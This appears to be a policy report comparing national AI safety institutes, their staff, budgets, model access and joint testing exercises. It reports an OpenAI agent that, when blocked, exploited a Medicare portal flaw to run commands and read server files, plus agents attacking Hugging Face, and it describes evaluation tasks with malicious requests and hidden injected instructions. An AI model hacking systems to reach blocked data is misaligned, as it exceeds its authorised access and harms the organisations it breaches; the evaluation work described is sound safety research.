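Australia signed a memorandum with the AI developer Anthropic before its institute had a head. Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on 1 April 2026, and it also covered data centres, energy, skills and start-ups. In its one clause on the institute, the parties promise "technical exchanges and collaborations" to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), the text is a statement of intent without legal effect. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to share findings on model risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but neither document includes a commitment to tests before release.

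The May memorandum with Britain covers joint research and sharing testing practices. The British government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement could also lead to staff exchanges.

ASD may have better access to models than the institute. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told the October inquiry that it could already use "the most advanced frontier models available", but only over a digital connection to the United States. She also suggested requiring companies to give the government early access to new models for testing, so ASD apparently doesn't have such access yet.

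### How an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had an old statistics portal where researchers could look up aggregate figures. In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research task on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, which also blocked access to some of the information it wanted.

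The agent found a flaw that let it send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

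The news spread slowly, first inside OpenAI and then inside the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. A minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
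| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
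| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained about the delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that the impact of the breach was minor.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, after Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said that the company had waited to understand the facts before notifying those affected, but would now notify them even with partial information. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach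 without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI had since warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

### The institute's part in the response

There is no sign that the institute took part in the forensic investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government launched it with ASD's help. A separate taskforce reviewed how agencies handle such incidents. The institute may have contributed to that review, since several federal agencies did, but the government hasn't published the full report.

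Leaving the server to ASD was sensible. The institute would have been more useful for studying the agent, for example by asking OpenAI for a record of the agent's actions and testing whether similar models behave the same way. The institute's stated research includes how advanced AI systems behave in complex environments, so the case fell within its remit.

The timeline reflects worse on the institute's advisory work. One of its four teams is responsible for passing information between the institute and other agencies, yet the institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email and four days after Services Australia had confirmed the flaw. OpenAI didn't alert the institute directly either. Kwon explained that his colleagues had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. An established institute that had regular dealings with the company would have been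 an obvious contact.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review and announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that companies would have to allow independent checks of their models and report cyber security incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* added that the regulator would draw on the institute's technical expertise.

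If parliament passes such a law, companies could no longer simply refuse to let the institute test their models, as they can in Britain. But ministers don't expect to introduce the bill until 2027, and the regulator, not the institute, would enforce the penalties. An Australian law also wouldn't stop the US government from asking American companies to hold a model back, as it did with Britain in September. In October, a parliamentary committee had recommended that ASD get early access to new models from companies that train them in Australia, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This suggests that some MPs saw ASD, not the institute, as the natural tester.

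Information Age and iTnews mention no new money or posts for the institute in the November package. The breach did not start the turn towards regulation, because Albanese had promised national AI standards and created an Office of AI in July, two months before he knew about the breach. It did make a stricter law easier to justify, and it came with a larger job for the institute. This effect is weaker than the crisis explanation predicts, since the institute has gained a prospective mandate but no known resources.

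### Whether a small start was reasonable

Critics had called the budget too small from the beginning. The Shepparton News reported that Senator David Pocock asked in June why the institute would get so much less than its counterparts in Britain and Canada. The IDM article also criticised the budget in July. The blog hey.paris pointed out that the institute's job advertisements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control, influence operations and wider systemic risks.

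The comparison with Britain is fair, since the British institute probably has around sixteen times as much money as the Australian one. Canada is a poorer example because its institute passed more than half of its first grant to others, so the Australian institute may have had more to spend on its own staff.

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) proposed A$100 million a year, about 13 times the current average, and noted that this was a minor sum in a federal budget of A$735 billion. That shows the government could afford it, but not that a new institute could spend it well, particularly one that had trouble opening on time with far less.

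The government defended the institute by arguing that it didn't need to do everything. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields, and the institute gives them independent advice. The National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that Ayres told senators the institute would have features comparable to those of its peers and could address the risks.

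This was a reasonable case for an advisory body. Seven or eight evaluators could test models already on sale, explain the British results to ministers and help regulators ask better questions. The case became much weaker in November, when the government chose the institute to assess frontier models under a law with penalties. Companies facing a fine would challenge a careless test, and a team that size could not examine every major release for all the risks listed in the job advertisements. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the testers were in the government's plan and how anyone would know they were capable.

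The institute could instead narrow its work. Most models reach Australia after their developers have released them elsewhere, and hey.paris argues that repeating foreign tests at that point would document problems more than prevent them. It suggests testing how well the AI systems in Australian government services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. Few foreign institutes would do that work, and it wouldn't require early access to models.

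## Kenya: membership of the international network without its own compute

Kenya became a founding member of the international network in November 2024, before it had anything called an AI safety institute, and it is the network's only African member. In 2025 Kenyan staff labelled the results of other institutes' tests and then wrote ten test tasks of their own. Two years after Kenya joined, there is still no documented case of it running a model.

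### A diplomatic office joined the network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Kenya hadn't signed the Seoul statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written shortly before the network's first meeting, listed it among the initial members. The members presumably wanted an African country, since one of their stated aims was to include more of the world.

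Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, according to Mabonga's report for the government news agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. His office mainly handles technology diplomacy, but it could join because the network admitted government offices with a mandate in AI safety as well as institutes.

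It is unclear when Kenya set up an institute, because no launch announcement or founding document seems to be public. The name "Kenya AISI" appears in the network's report on its July 2025 test. A month after the test, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Stephanie Kasaon of the AI Action Lab, who co-wrote the paper, had contributed to the July test.

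Both can be true if the institute was a name that a few people used when they worked with the network. The Action Lab appears to be part of Thigo's office. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes the Lab's work on digital payments, the foreign service and AI policy, among other subjects, but never mentions an AI safety institute. One month's newsletter is thin evidence, but the office would probably have mentioned an institute it was proud of. Since November 2024, Kenya has been recognised as having an institute, whatever the institute's legal status.

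### From labelling answers to writing tasks

In the network's February 2025 multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. Adan and colleagues report that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

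Kenya's role grew in the July exercise, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that good public test sets for agents were scarce, so the institutes adapted tasks from existing ones. Kenya instead wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and impersonation. It also wrote the tools for them, which are small programs that imitate an action, such as sending a message, without doing it. Writing these tools takes some programming skill, so they are the first public sign that Kenya's team could do part of an evaluator's job.

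In another fraud task from the exercise, which may or may not be one of Kenya's ten, the user tells the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account. The agent can use a set of simulated tools or answer the user directly. The evaluators record its reasoning, every tool call and its final reply.

Because the request is malicious, the agent passes only if it refuses outright, and it fails if it carries out any part of the transfer. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user for more information. Human annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had started to help, but some of the language models used as automated judges marked it as a pass because the harm was incomplete. In the stolen accounts case, the automated judges wrongly classified the request itself as harmless.

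Kenya's ten tasks almost certainly follow the same rule. Only 13 fraud tasks had a harmless request, each with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and those seem to have come from a public test set that France contributed.

The pass rate is the number of tasks that human annotators marked as passes, divided by all tasks. Kenya's analysis gives these rates for the Kiswahili version of the whole test:

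| Kiswahili tasks | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, malicious request (64 tasks) | 39% | 19% |
| Fraud, hidden malicious instruction (13) | 100% | 0% |
| Leaks of sensitive information (79) | 52% | 24% |
| All 156 tasks | 51% | 20% |

An agent also failed those tasks if it refused the user's harmless request, so Model B's zero doesn't mean that it committed fraud 13 times. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but a 30-point gap between the models is too large to be noise. The Kenyan analysts also found that Model B was especially willing to help with phishing and impersonation, the subjects of Kenya's own tasks.

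Kenya's annotators disagreed with one automated judge on 38% of the Kiswahili tasks and with the other on 42%. If the annotators were right, about two in five scores would have been wrong without Kiswahili speakers.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

Kenya's larger role in July did not give it control of the test. Adan and colleagues divide control over an evaluation into design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, control over the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs. An institute has infrastructure authority only if a provider can't withdraw those resources at will.

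They also split design authority into framework authority, which means setting rules such as what counts as harm, which automated judges to use and how to analyse the results, and content authority, which means adding tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. In July Kenya gained content authority, while Singapore wrote the annotation guides, ran Kenya's tasks on its Moonshot platform and led the analysis.

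France, the only other institute that added tasks without leading part of the exercise, had capacity that Kenya lacked. The French evaluators rewrote the automated judge's instructions, which they thought included an unnecessary question, and then ran the complete test on a model they hosted themselves. Kenya's analysts thought the judges needed adjusting for Kiswahili, but there is no record that they could test a correction. Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the test or reuse its data. But Kenya may have been content with this division of labour.

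Adan and colleagues say, without citing a source, that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate. They also say that it has no dedicated compute on the public record. Four Kenyans contributed to the July test, but no public staff list shows whether they hold permanent posts. Adan and Wiaterek may have first-hand knowledge of the team and mandate, since both belong to the Centre for AI Security and Access, which met the Action Lab in January 2026 to discuss collaborating on an AI safety prize. That contact also makes them slightly less independent. The finding about compute is better supported because it fits everything else that is public about the institute.

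Lack of compute is probably not what stops Kenya from running this kind of test, though. Moonshot is free, and rerunning Kenya's ten tasks in English and Kiswahili on a new model would take only 20 agent runs through a company's ordinary paid service. Adan and colleagues also report that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation whose independence they rated as high, designed, ran and published a speech-recognition evaluation with about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for by a foundation grant. A Kenyan institute could do something similar with a small budget it controls and one or two people with time for the work. It would need far more to host a large model or repeat the British institute's cyber tests.

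In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that a model can pass every safety test for frontier models and still do harm where people use it. She sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, and her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. An institute that only adds tasks to other people's tests, with no authority over the framework, can't put such harms at the centre. Compute would solve only part of this problem. An institute can test a translation model in the usual way, but to find out whether a lender excludes market traders, it has to examine the lender's data and decisions, which requires legal access more than compute.

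### Agreements and planned compute in 2026

Kenya made several announcements in 2026 that could affect its capacity, the largest of which concerns computing. According to the January newsletter, Thigo's office was in talks with the African technology company Cassava Technologies about a planned deployment of 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors in Kenya. That would be ample for almost any test an AI safety institute might run. But under the plan described in the newsletter, start-ups, universities, research bodies and companies would share the machines, with no time reserved for safety evaluation. When Adan and colleagues checked in December 2025, they found no documented programme giving researchers access to Cassava's computers.

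The Action Lab will have some influence because it is choosing the first uses for the machines. It had also picked 17 national AI projects from a list of 40, in areas that included trust and safety. Giving an evaluation team a few hours a month on the machines would use almost none of the scheme's capacity, so whether the Lab asks for that time will be informative.

In September Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic. Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* reports that Thigo had met the company's chief executive earlier in the year, and also Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, who now leads Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team. The declaration covers safety and evaluation among many other subjects, and KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* says it aims to strengthen Kenya's ability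 to take part in evaluating new technologies. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports no funding, compute, tools or timetable. The declaration is weaker than the agreements under which the British and American institutes test unreleased models. Much of it concerns education, healthcare and public services, which a company has commercial reasons to pursue.

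That month Thigo also said Kenya was working with other countries, including Australia and Britain, on a declaration about AI safety, with a focus on children (Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* gives no sum of money or date). The Cabinet had created a standing committee on AI on 30 June to steer national strategy, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* reported that the national AI policy was still a draft in September. An institute might expect to get its mandate and budget from the committee and the policy, but neither is known to have provided them.

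Some capacity is growing elsewhere, at the public university JKUAT. Thigo inaugurated its AI centre in December 2025, and the university describes the centre as Kenya's national AI hub. If the government ever wants to equip an institute quickly, it could designate a centre like this one, as Singapore did.

### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, test sets for at least 25 African languages, and an annual safety forum under the African Union. They argue that the continent faces distinct risks, such as AI-generated disinformation in fragile elections, and has little say in how others define safety. Only 26.8% of the African states they considered showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

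Adan and colleagues say an institution of this kind would need several years of funding, dedicated compute, and authority over what it tests. They also propose changing the joint exercises so that every participant gets direct access to the models and leads at least one part. Changing the exercises would be much cheaper and would depend only on the institutes that run them.

A shared institute makes financial sense because few African governments could pay for a full evaluation team alone and languages such as Kiswahili are spoken in several countries. But it would be slow to build, because governments would have to agree on a host, a budget and whose risks come first. Nobody seems to have committed money to it. Meanwhile, individual countries are starting smaller projects. In October Eswatini launched an AI standards centre meant to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to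 Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

### What Kenya's partners are doing for its capacity

Kenya's record up to July 2025 seems to fit the partner explanation, since its staff went from labelling answers to writing tasks and tools within five months. On this reading, the network's exercises taught Kenya's team how an evaluation works, and the newer agreements with Anthropic, Britain and Australia will provide what it still lacks. If so, Kenya is likely to publish a small test of its own, most naturally its ten fraud tasks on newer models, and then run some of the models itself in the network's next exercise. A budget for the institute, job advertisements for evaluators or reserved time on Cassava's processors would also support this explanation.

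The less hopeful reading is that partners' help lets Kenya take part without ever acquiring capacity. Singapore has the platform and knows how to use it, so it is simpler for everyone if Singapore runs the tests and Kenya supplies tasks and language skills. Kenya gets a seat, credited authors and invitations, and nobody involved has much reason to ask for more. If this is right, Kenya will play much the same part in the next exercise, sign further declarations and publish nothing on its own, and its institute will still appear mainly in other people's reports.

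The second reading fits the period since July 2025 better, because no Kenyan test has become public in that time, although one would have required few resources. Kenya's unchanged role in the exercises is weaker evidence, because Adan and colleagues found no later exercise in which it could have changed. But if Kenya's testing stops whenever its partners stop organising exercises, the capacity probably belonged to the partners. This judgement rests on two exercises and a sparse public record, and a single published rerun of the fraud tasks would put it in doubt.

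## What separated institutes that gained capacity from those that did not

Governments' staff figures for their institutes are hard to compare. Britain counts technical staff, Japan counts everyone including people on loan, and Kenya publishes no count. The international network's joint testing exercises are the only setting in which all ten members worked on the same tests, and Adan and colleagues classified what each member did in them. They found reports on a pilot in November 2024 and larger exercises in February and July 2025, but found no later exercise up to October 2026.

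### Who led, designed and ran the joint tests

Adan and colleagues made one record for each member in each exercise, which gives 29 records because the United States skipped the third. They recorded whether the member led all or part of the design, added something new (such as tasks, metrics or its own variation of the test), or only translated, labelled and analysed. They also recorded whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no recorded runs. In the table, "designed" counts the exercises a member led or added something new to.

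| Member | Led | Designed | Ran models | When it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | All three exercises |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | All three exercises |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 | February and July 2025 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 | July 2025 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | November 2024 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | February 2025 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 | July 2025 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 | July 2025 |
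| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | None recorded |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | None recorded |

France, South Korea and the EU AI Office had no recorded runs in February but ran tests in July. Japan, by contrast, ran tests in February but in July only translated, labelled and analysed. It co-led the February multilingual exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan and Australia reran the prompts in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

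The July runs are better evidence that the Korean institute has evaluators than its own publications are. According to Seah and colleagues, the institute tested one model at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and repeated the test five times at each setting. If every repeat covered the 156 tasks of the main test, that makes almost 8,600 agent runs. It also compared six other models of different sizes.

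The EU AI Office ran cyber security tests with Britain and Australia. They gave each of two models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking tasks, for a total of 2,380 attempts in one full round.

The coding has several weaknesses, most of which Adan and colleagues acknowledge. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. The February record for the EU AI Office rests on weak evidence, and its apparent progress may partly reflect better reporting. The exercises covered different subjects, and the institutes that led them directed the analysis and probably described their own work most fully.

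Another problem is that the records describe countries' contributions, which did not always come from an institute. The July report names about 14 Australian researchers, the most from any member, and it came out four months before the Australian government announced an institute. The reports show that Australians ran models in both 2025 exercises, a point the government's own account leaves vague. But the new institute apparently did not inherit that capacity.

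Japan's record has the same problem. The Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that the Japanese institute lacked the staff to evaluate models, yet Japan had run tests in February 2025. Researchers from partner bodies probably helped. One contributor was Satoshi Sekine of the National Institute of Informatics, which had written some of the prompts. Japan may have retreated in July only because such researchers were busy elsewhere.

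### Eleven institutes side by side

Adding India, which is outside the network, makes eleven cases. "Early access" in the table means permission to test models before their release.

| Institute | At founding | Latest staff figure | Compute and early access | What came before its main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million and promises of access | Over 100 technical | Undisclosed but large compute; early access, interrupted in September 2026 | AI incidents in 2026 |
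| United States | No budget for four months, then $10 million a year | About 30 technical (estimate) | Cloud computing; agreements with up to five developers | Companies' promises to the government |
| Japan | Small office with no testing task | 31, including shared staff | Test environment still planned in April 2026; no early access on record | Comparison with Britain |
| South Korea | Office in a research institute | Unknown | Ran models in 2025; no early access on record | Joint exercises |
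| Singapore | Research centre with S$50 million | Unknown | Own testing platform; no early access on record | No clear change |
| France | Four existing public bodies | Unknown | Ran a model in 2025; no early access on record | Its own founding plan |
| India | Hub for partner institutions | Unknown | Unknown | No recorded change |
| Canada | C$50 million, over half for outside grants | Unknown | No recorded test; no settled access | A national strategy |
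| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | Unknown | No test of its own; no early access on record | Breach of a government website |
| Kenya | Diplomatic office | Unknown | No compute of its own; no early access on record | Joint exercises |
| EU AI Office | Regulator awaiting its powers | 36 or 37 in the safety unit | Ran models in 2025; legal right to demand access since August 2026 | The AI Act |

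The institutes of Britain, the United States and Singapore started with little gap between their stated role and their technical capacity. Japan's is the clearest case of an institute that started without testing and later did some. The South Korean and French institutes and the EU AI Office also ran tests after they were founded. The institutes of Australia, Canada, Kenya and India are not known to have run any tests of their own.

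### Staff and directors

If institutes grow through their staff, as Tilcsik's budgeting agency did, they should run tests that nobody required before they gain resources. South Korea fits the first part of this pattern, because its researchers ran the temperature study even though the main exercise did not depend on it. There are no good public figures for the institute's budget or headcount, so we don't know whether resources followed.

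In Britain and Australia, the money came before most of the evaluators, and in the United States it came within weeks of the first director's arrival. Japan's case is less clear, but borrowed experts seem not to have been enough to make its institute grow. Japanese researchers ran tests ten months before the prime minister ordered the expansion, which may have shown ministers what was possible. But the recorded testing then stopped, officials justified the expansion by pointing to Britain, and the institute's own cyber test came after the order.

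Directors seem to have mattered less than studies of other organisations suggest. The EU AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Politico. The Office still ran its cyber tests during that period. The American institute lost two directors within three months in 2026 and was still testing models that July, though by November it had no leader, according to the headline of Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026).

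The principal in Hallett's school could change what teachers did by monitoring them, but the director of an AI safety institute cannot raise its budget or make a company hand over a model. Ministers therefore make most of the decisions that affect capacity. A vacant directorship may still slow recruitment, which the EU unit also found difficult.

### What partners passed on

The best evidence for growth through partners is that three members ran tests in July 2025 that they had not run in February. The organisers also refined their methods between exercises, for example by using two automated judges instead of one and hiding the judges' scores from the human annotators. But five months is a short time to train an evaluator from scratch. The French and Korean institutes could call on experienced colleagues, and the EU AI Office was preparing to enforce a law. The exercises more likely gave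 existing specialists a method and a reason to use it than trained new ones.

Tools spread easily between institutes. The cyber tests used software from the American institute, although the United States did not take part, and Britain supplied the statistical method. Some findings also make testing cheaper. Seah and colleagues report that the two models gained almost nothing from a limit above 1 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and that more than five attempts per task added little precision. The exercise had allowed 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts, so adopting the lower figures would cut an institute's maximum token budget to a fifth. That helps a small office, though stronger models may make better use of a larger budget.

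Access to unreleased models did not spread. Thurnherr argues that Britain and the United States should not share it by default, because a leak could damage the trust of the companies that provide the models and help rival states catch up. She would also withhold the results of pre-release tests until the model is released.

The cases of Canada and Kenya suggest that taking part in exercises is not enough to gain technical capacity. Both contributed to the February and July exercises, and Canada had about nine names on the July report, more than France. Neither has a recorded test of its own, though Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise.

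Partners probably had more effect as a standard of comparison. Japan's ruling party and prime minister both compared their institute with the British one, and the order came with a much larger budget. A senator in Australia made the same comparison, but the budget did not change. Comparison seems to raise budgets only when the people who control the money mind being behind.

### Money and mandates after the 2026 incidents

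Several governments faced the same shocks in 2026, including the appearance of Claude Mythos in April, the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Britain, Canada and Australia also had cyber-attacks or breaches of their government systems.

Britain announced £120 million for its institute in October, two days after the emergency over PHP. Canada announced C$2 million in December, days after it disclosed an attack on government systems. At recent exchange rates, the Canadian sum is about a hundredth of the British one. The British money exceeds its institute's estimated annual budget, while the Canadian money is at most a fifth of its institute's.

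Other governments responded mainly with new duties. Australia included them in its planned law, and Japan in the draft plan that followed Mythos. Japan's large budget had come months earlier.

The United States gave its institute no new money and kept most of its findings private. The halt in publication began in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and continued after the July incidents.

The largest sum therefore went to the institute that needed it least. One reason may be that an institute with over 100 technical staff can spend new money quickly, while one with eight evaluators would first have to recruit. Ministers under pressure may also prefer to fund a body whose work they have already seen. Either way, a crisis would widen the gap between strong and weak institutes, which is nearly the opposite of what the crisis explanation predicts.

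Britain's example does not clearly support this, however, because its government might have raised the funding without the incidents. It was about to present its annual budget and was preparing to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency. Canada's C$2 million may also be a first instalment, because the announcement came so soon after the attack.

### A legal right to demand access: the EU AI Office

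Law may be a fifth driver. Meyer and Rowan expected governments to avoid inspecting what they had created, but a law can set a deadline for an institution to act. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues distinguished the EU from the first institutes because its standards feed into regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a legal basis but no right to test companies' models, and Australia does not expect to introduce its bill until 2027. Of the eleven cases, only the EU has such a testing right in force. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

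Until then, the Office depended on companies' goodwill like everyone else. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use it. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. In Europe, only the British institute had tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

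The Office can now demand documents from a model's developer, run its own evaluation and ask for corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Office can also restrict or withdraw a model, according to tportal. A company that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. One of the Office's six units is responsible for the most capable models and checks how companies handle risks such as chemical and biological attacks, loss of control, cyber-attacks and mass manipulation.

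Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit's staff at 36, and tportal puts it at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". These are most likely the same people, but if not, the Office has about 75 people for this work. Even 37 officials would be roughly a third as many as the British institute's technical staff, and some of them presumably write legal and policy documents instead of testing models. Matthieu Delescluse, who has led the unit since January, trained as a neuroscientist but has no direct experience in AI safety.

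The AI Office first used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives 24 August. Mätzler may be better placed to know because his firm represents model developers. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

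The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays press coverage. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

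Most institutes could not make such requests, but the requests are not tests. No evaluation under the new powers had become public by early December. Uuk describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories evidently thought the Office did not yet have that capacity. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, which may help.

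Martino Lena makes the related objection that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. A regulator with full access may therefore only be able to check that they met their own criteria. She proposes a public classification of these choices. More evaluators would also help, since someone who can design a better test can show why the company's test was inadequate.

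The law seems to have helped the Office build capacity. The Office ran its cyber tests in July 2025, a year before its powers began, which suggests that a fixed date gave it a reason to prepare. But the law did not solve its hiring problems, and it gave the Office a right of access to models long before the Office had a staff to match Britain's. Britain has evaluators but no such right, and lost access to a model for that reason. The EU may have too few evaluators to use its right.

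The scope of the right is also unclear. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. If the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Brussels, as it did with London, they would have to choose between refusing the request and risking a European fine. They might avoid that choice by not offering the models in Europe.

An institute with the legal power to compel companies to share information might be freer to pass on what it learned to other institutes. Thurnherr advises the British and American institutes to protect their relationships with companies, but she notes that those relationships would matter less if the institutes had this power.

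### Institutes that stayed the same

The remaining expectation is that an institute collects memberships and agreements but does no testing of its own. Kenya fits this best, as it has a seat in the network and a joint declaration with Anthropic but has published no test since the July exercise. Canada fits only in part because it also has no documented test, but the government has given its institute more money and research projects.

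This judgement can easily be premature. In late 2025, an observer could reasonably have called Japan's institute decoupled, or at least thin, but less than a year later it had tested two models' hacking skills.

The American case has the opposite problem. Officials stopped most of the institute's reports, so the lack of new published assessments between July and late 2026 did not mean that it had stopped testing.

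### Whether strong founding bodies explain the differences

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on later pressure, is that some institutes began with good researchers and ran tests as soon as they had the chance, while the rest began without such researchers. The July 2025 exercise supports this. The Korean institute was only eight months old and the French one not yet six, so staff, partners and crises had had little time to change them. Singapore's research centre had money and staff before its designation, and Australia's researchers did not need an institute. Kenya, whose representatives came from a diplomatic office, ran no tests.

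Canada is the clearest exception. It has an experienced National Research Council and three national AI institutes, yet none of them led to a recorded model run in the network. Over half of the safety institute's first budget went to outside researchers, so it could not call on the country's expertise at short notice. The EU AI Office is a less certain exception in the other direction. It repurposed an existing part of the Commission, and nothing suggests that part had tested frontier models before.

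The founding body also can't explain why an institute changed while that body stayed the same. Japan's institute had the same host agency in 2024, when testing models was not among its tasks, and in 2026, when it published scores. The host's long experience in information security probably explains why the institute's test was about hacking, and the prime minister's order probably explains its timing. The strength of the founding body seems to determine how soon an institute can run a first test, and later political decisions seem to determine how large it becomes.

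No institute got early access to unreleased models from its founding body, however strong that body was. The British and American institutes had access because their governments had secured promises from the companies, and the EU had it because of a law. No early access is recorded for the other institutes. In every recorded case, then, access came by a different route from evaluators and compute.

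### What eleven cases over three years cannot settle

Staff, partners, crises, law and founding bodies are five possible causes of the difference. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations and only eleven institutes, so a pattern that fits every case could still be a coincidence. Kenya, for example, is much poorer than the other countries and also had the weakest founding body, so its record isn't enough to tell which of these mattered.

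The cases are also not independent. Japan expanded partly because of Britain, the network's members learned from the same exercises, and the July incidents reached every government at once. If one country's decision causes another's, counting both as separate evidence for the same cause overstates the evidence.

The measurements are also uneven. Only Britain, Japan and the EU safety unit have a usable staff figure, and the American one is an estimate from a ratio. For the other seven, outsiders could not tell if a team had doubled or halved. The observations also end too early for several of the changes to have had an effect. Japan had hardly begun its expansion by the last official count, Australia's new duties await a bill, and the EU's powers were four months old in December 2026.

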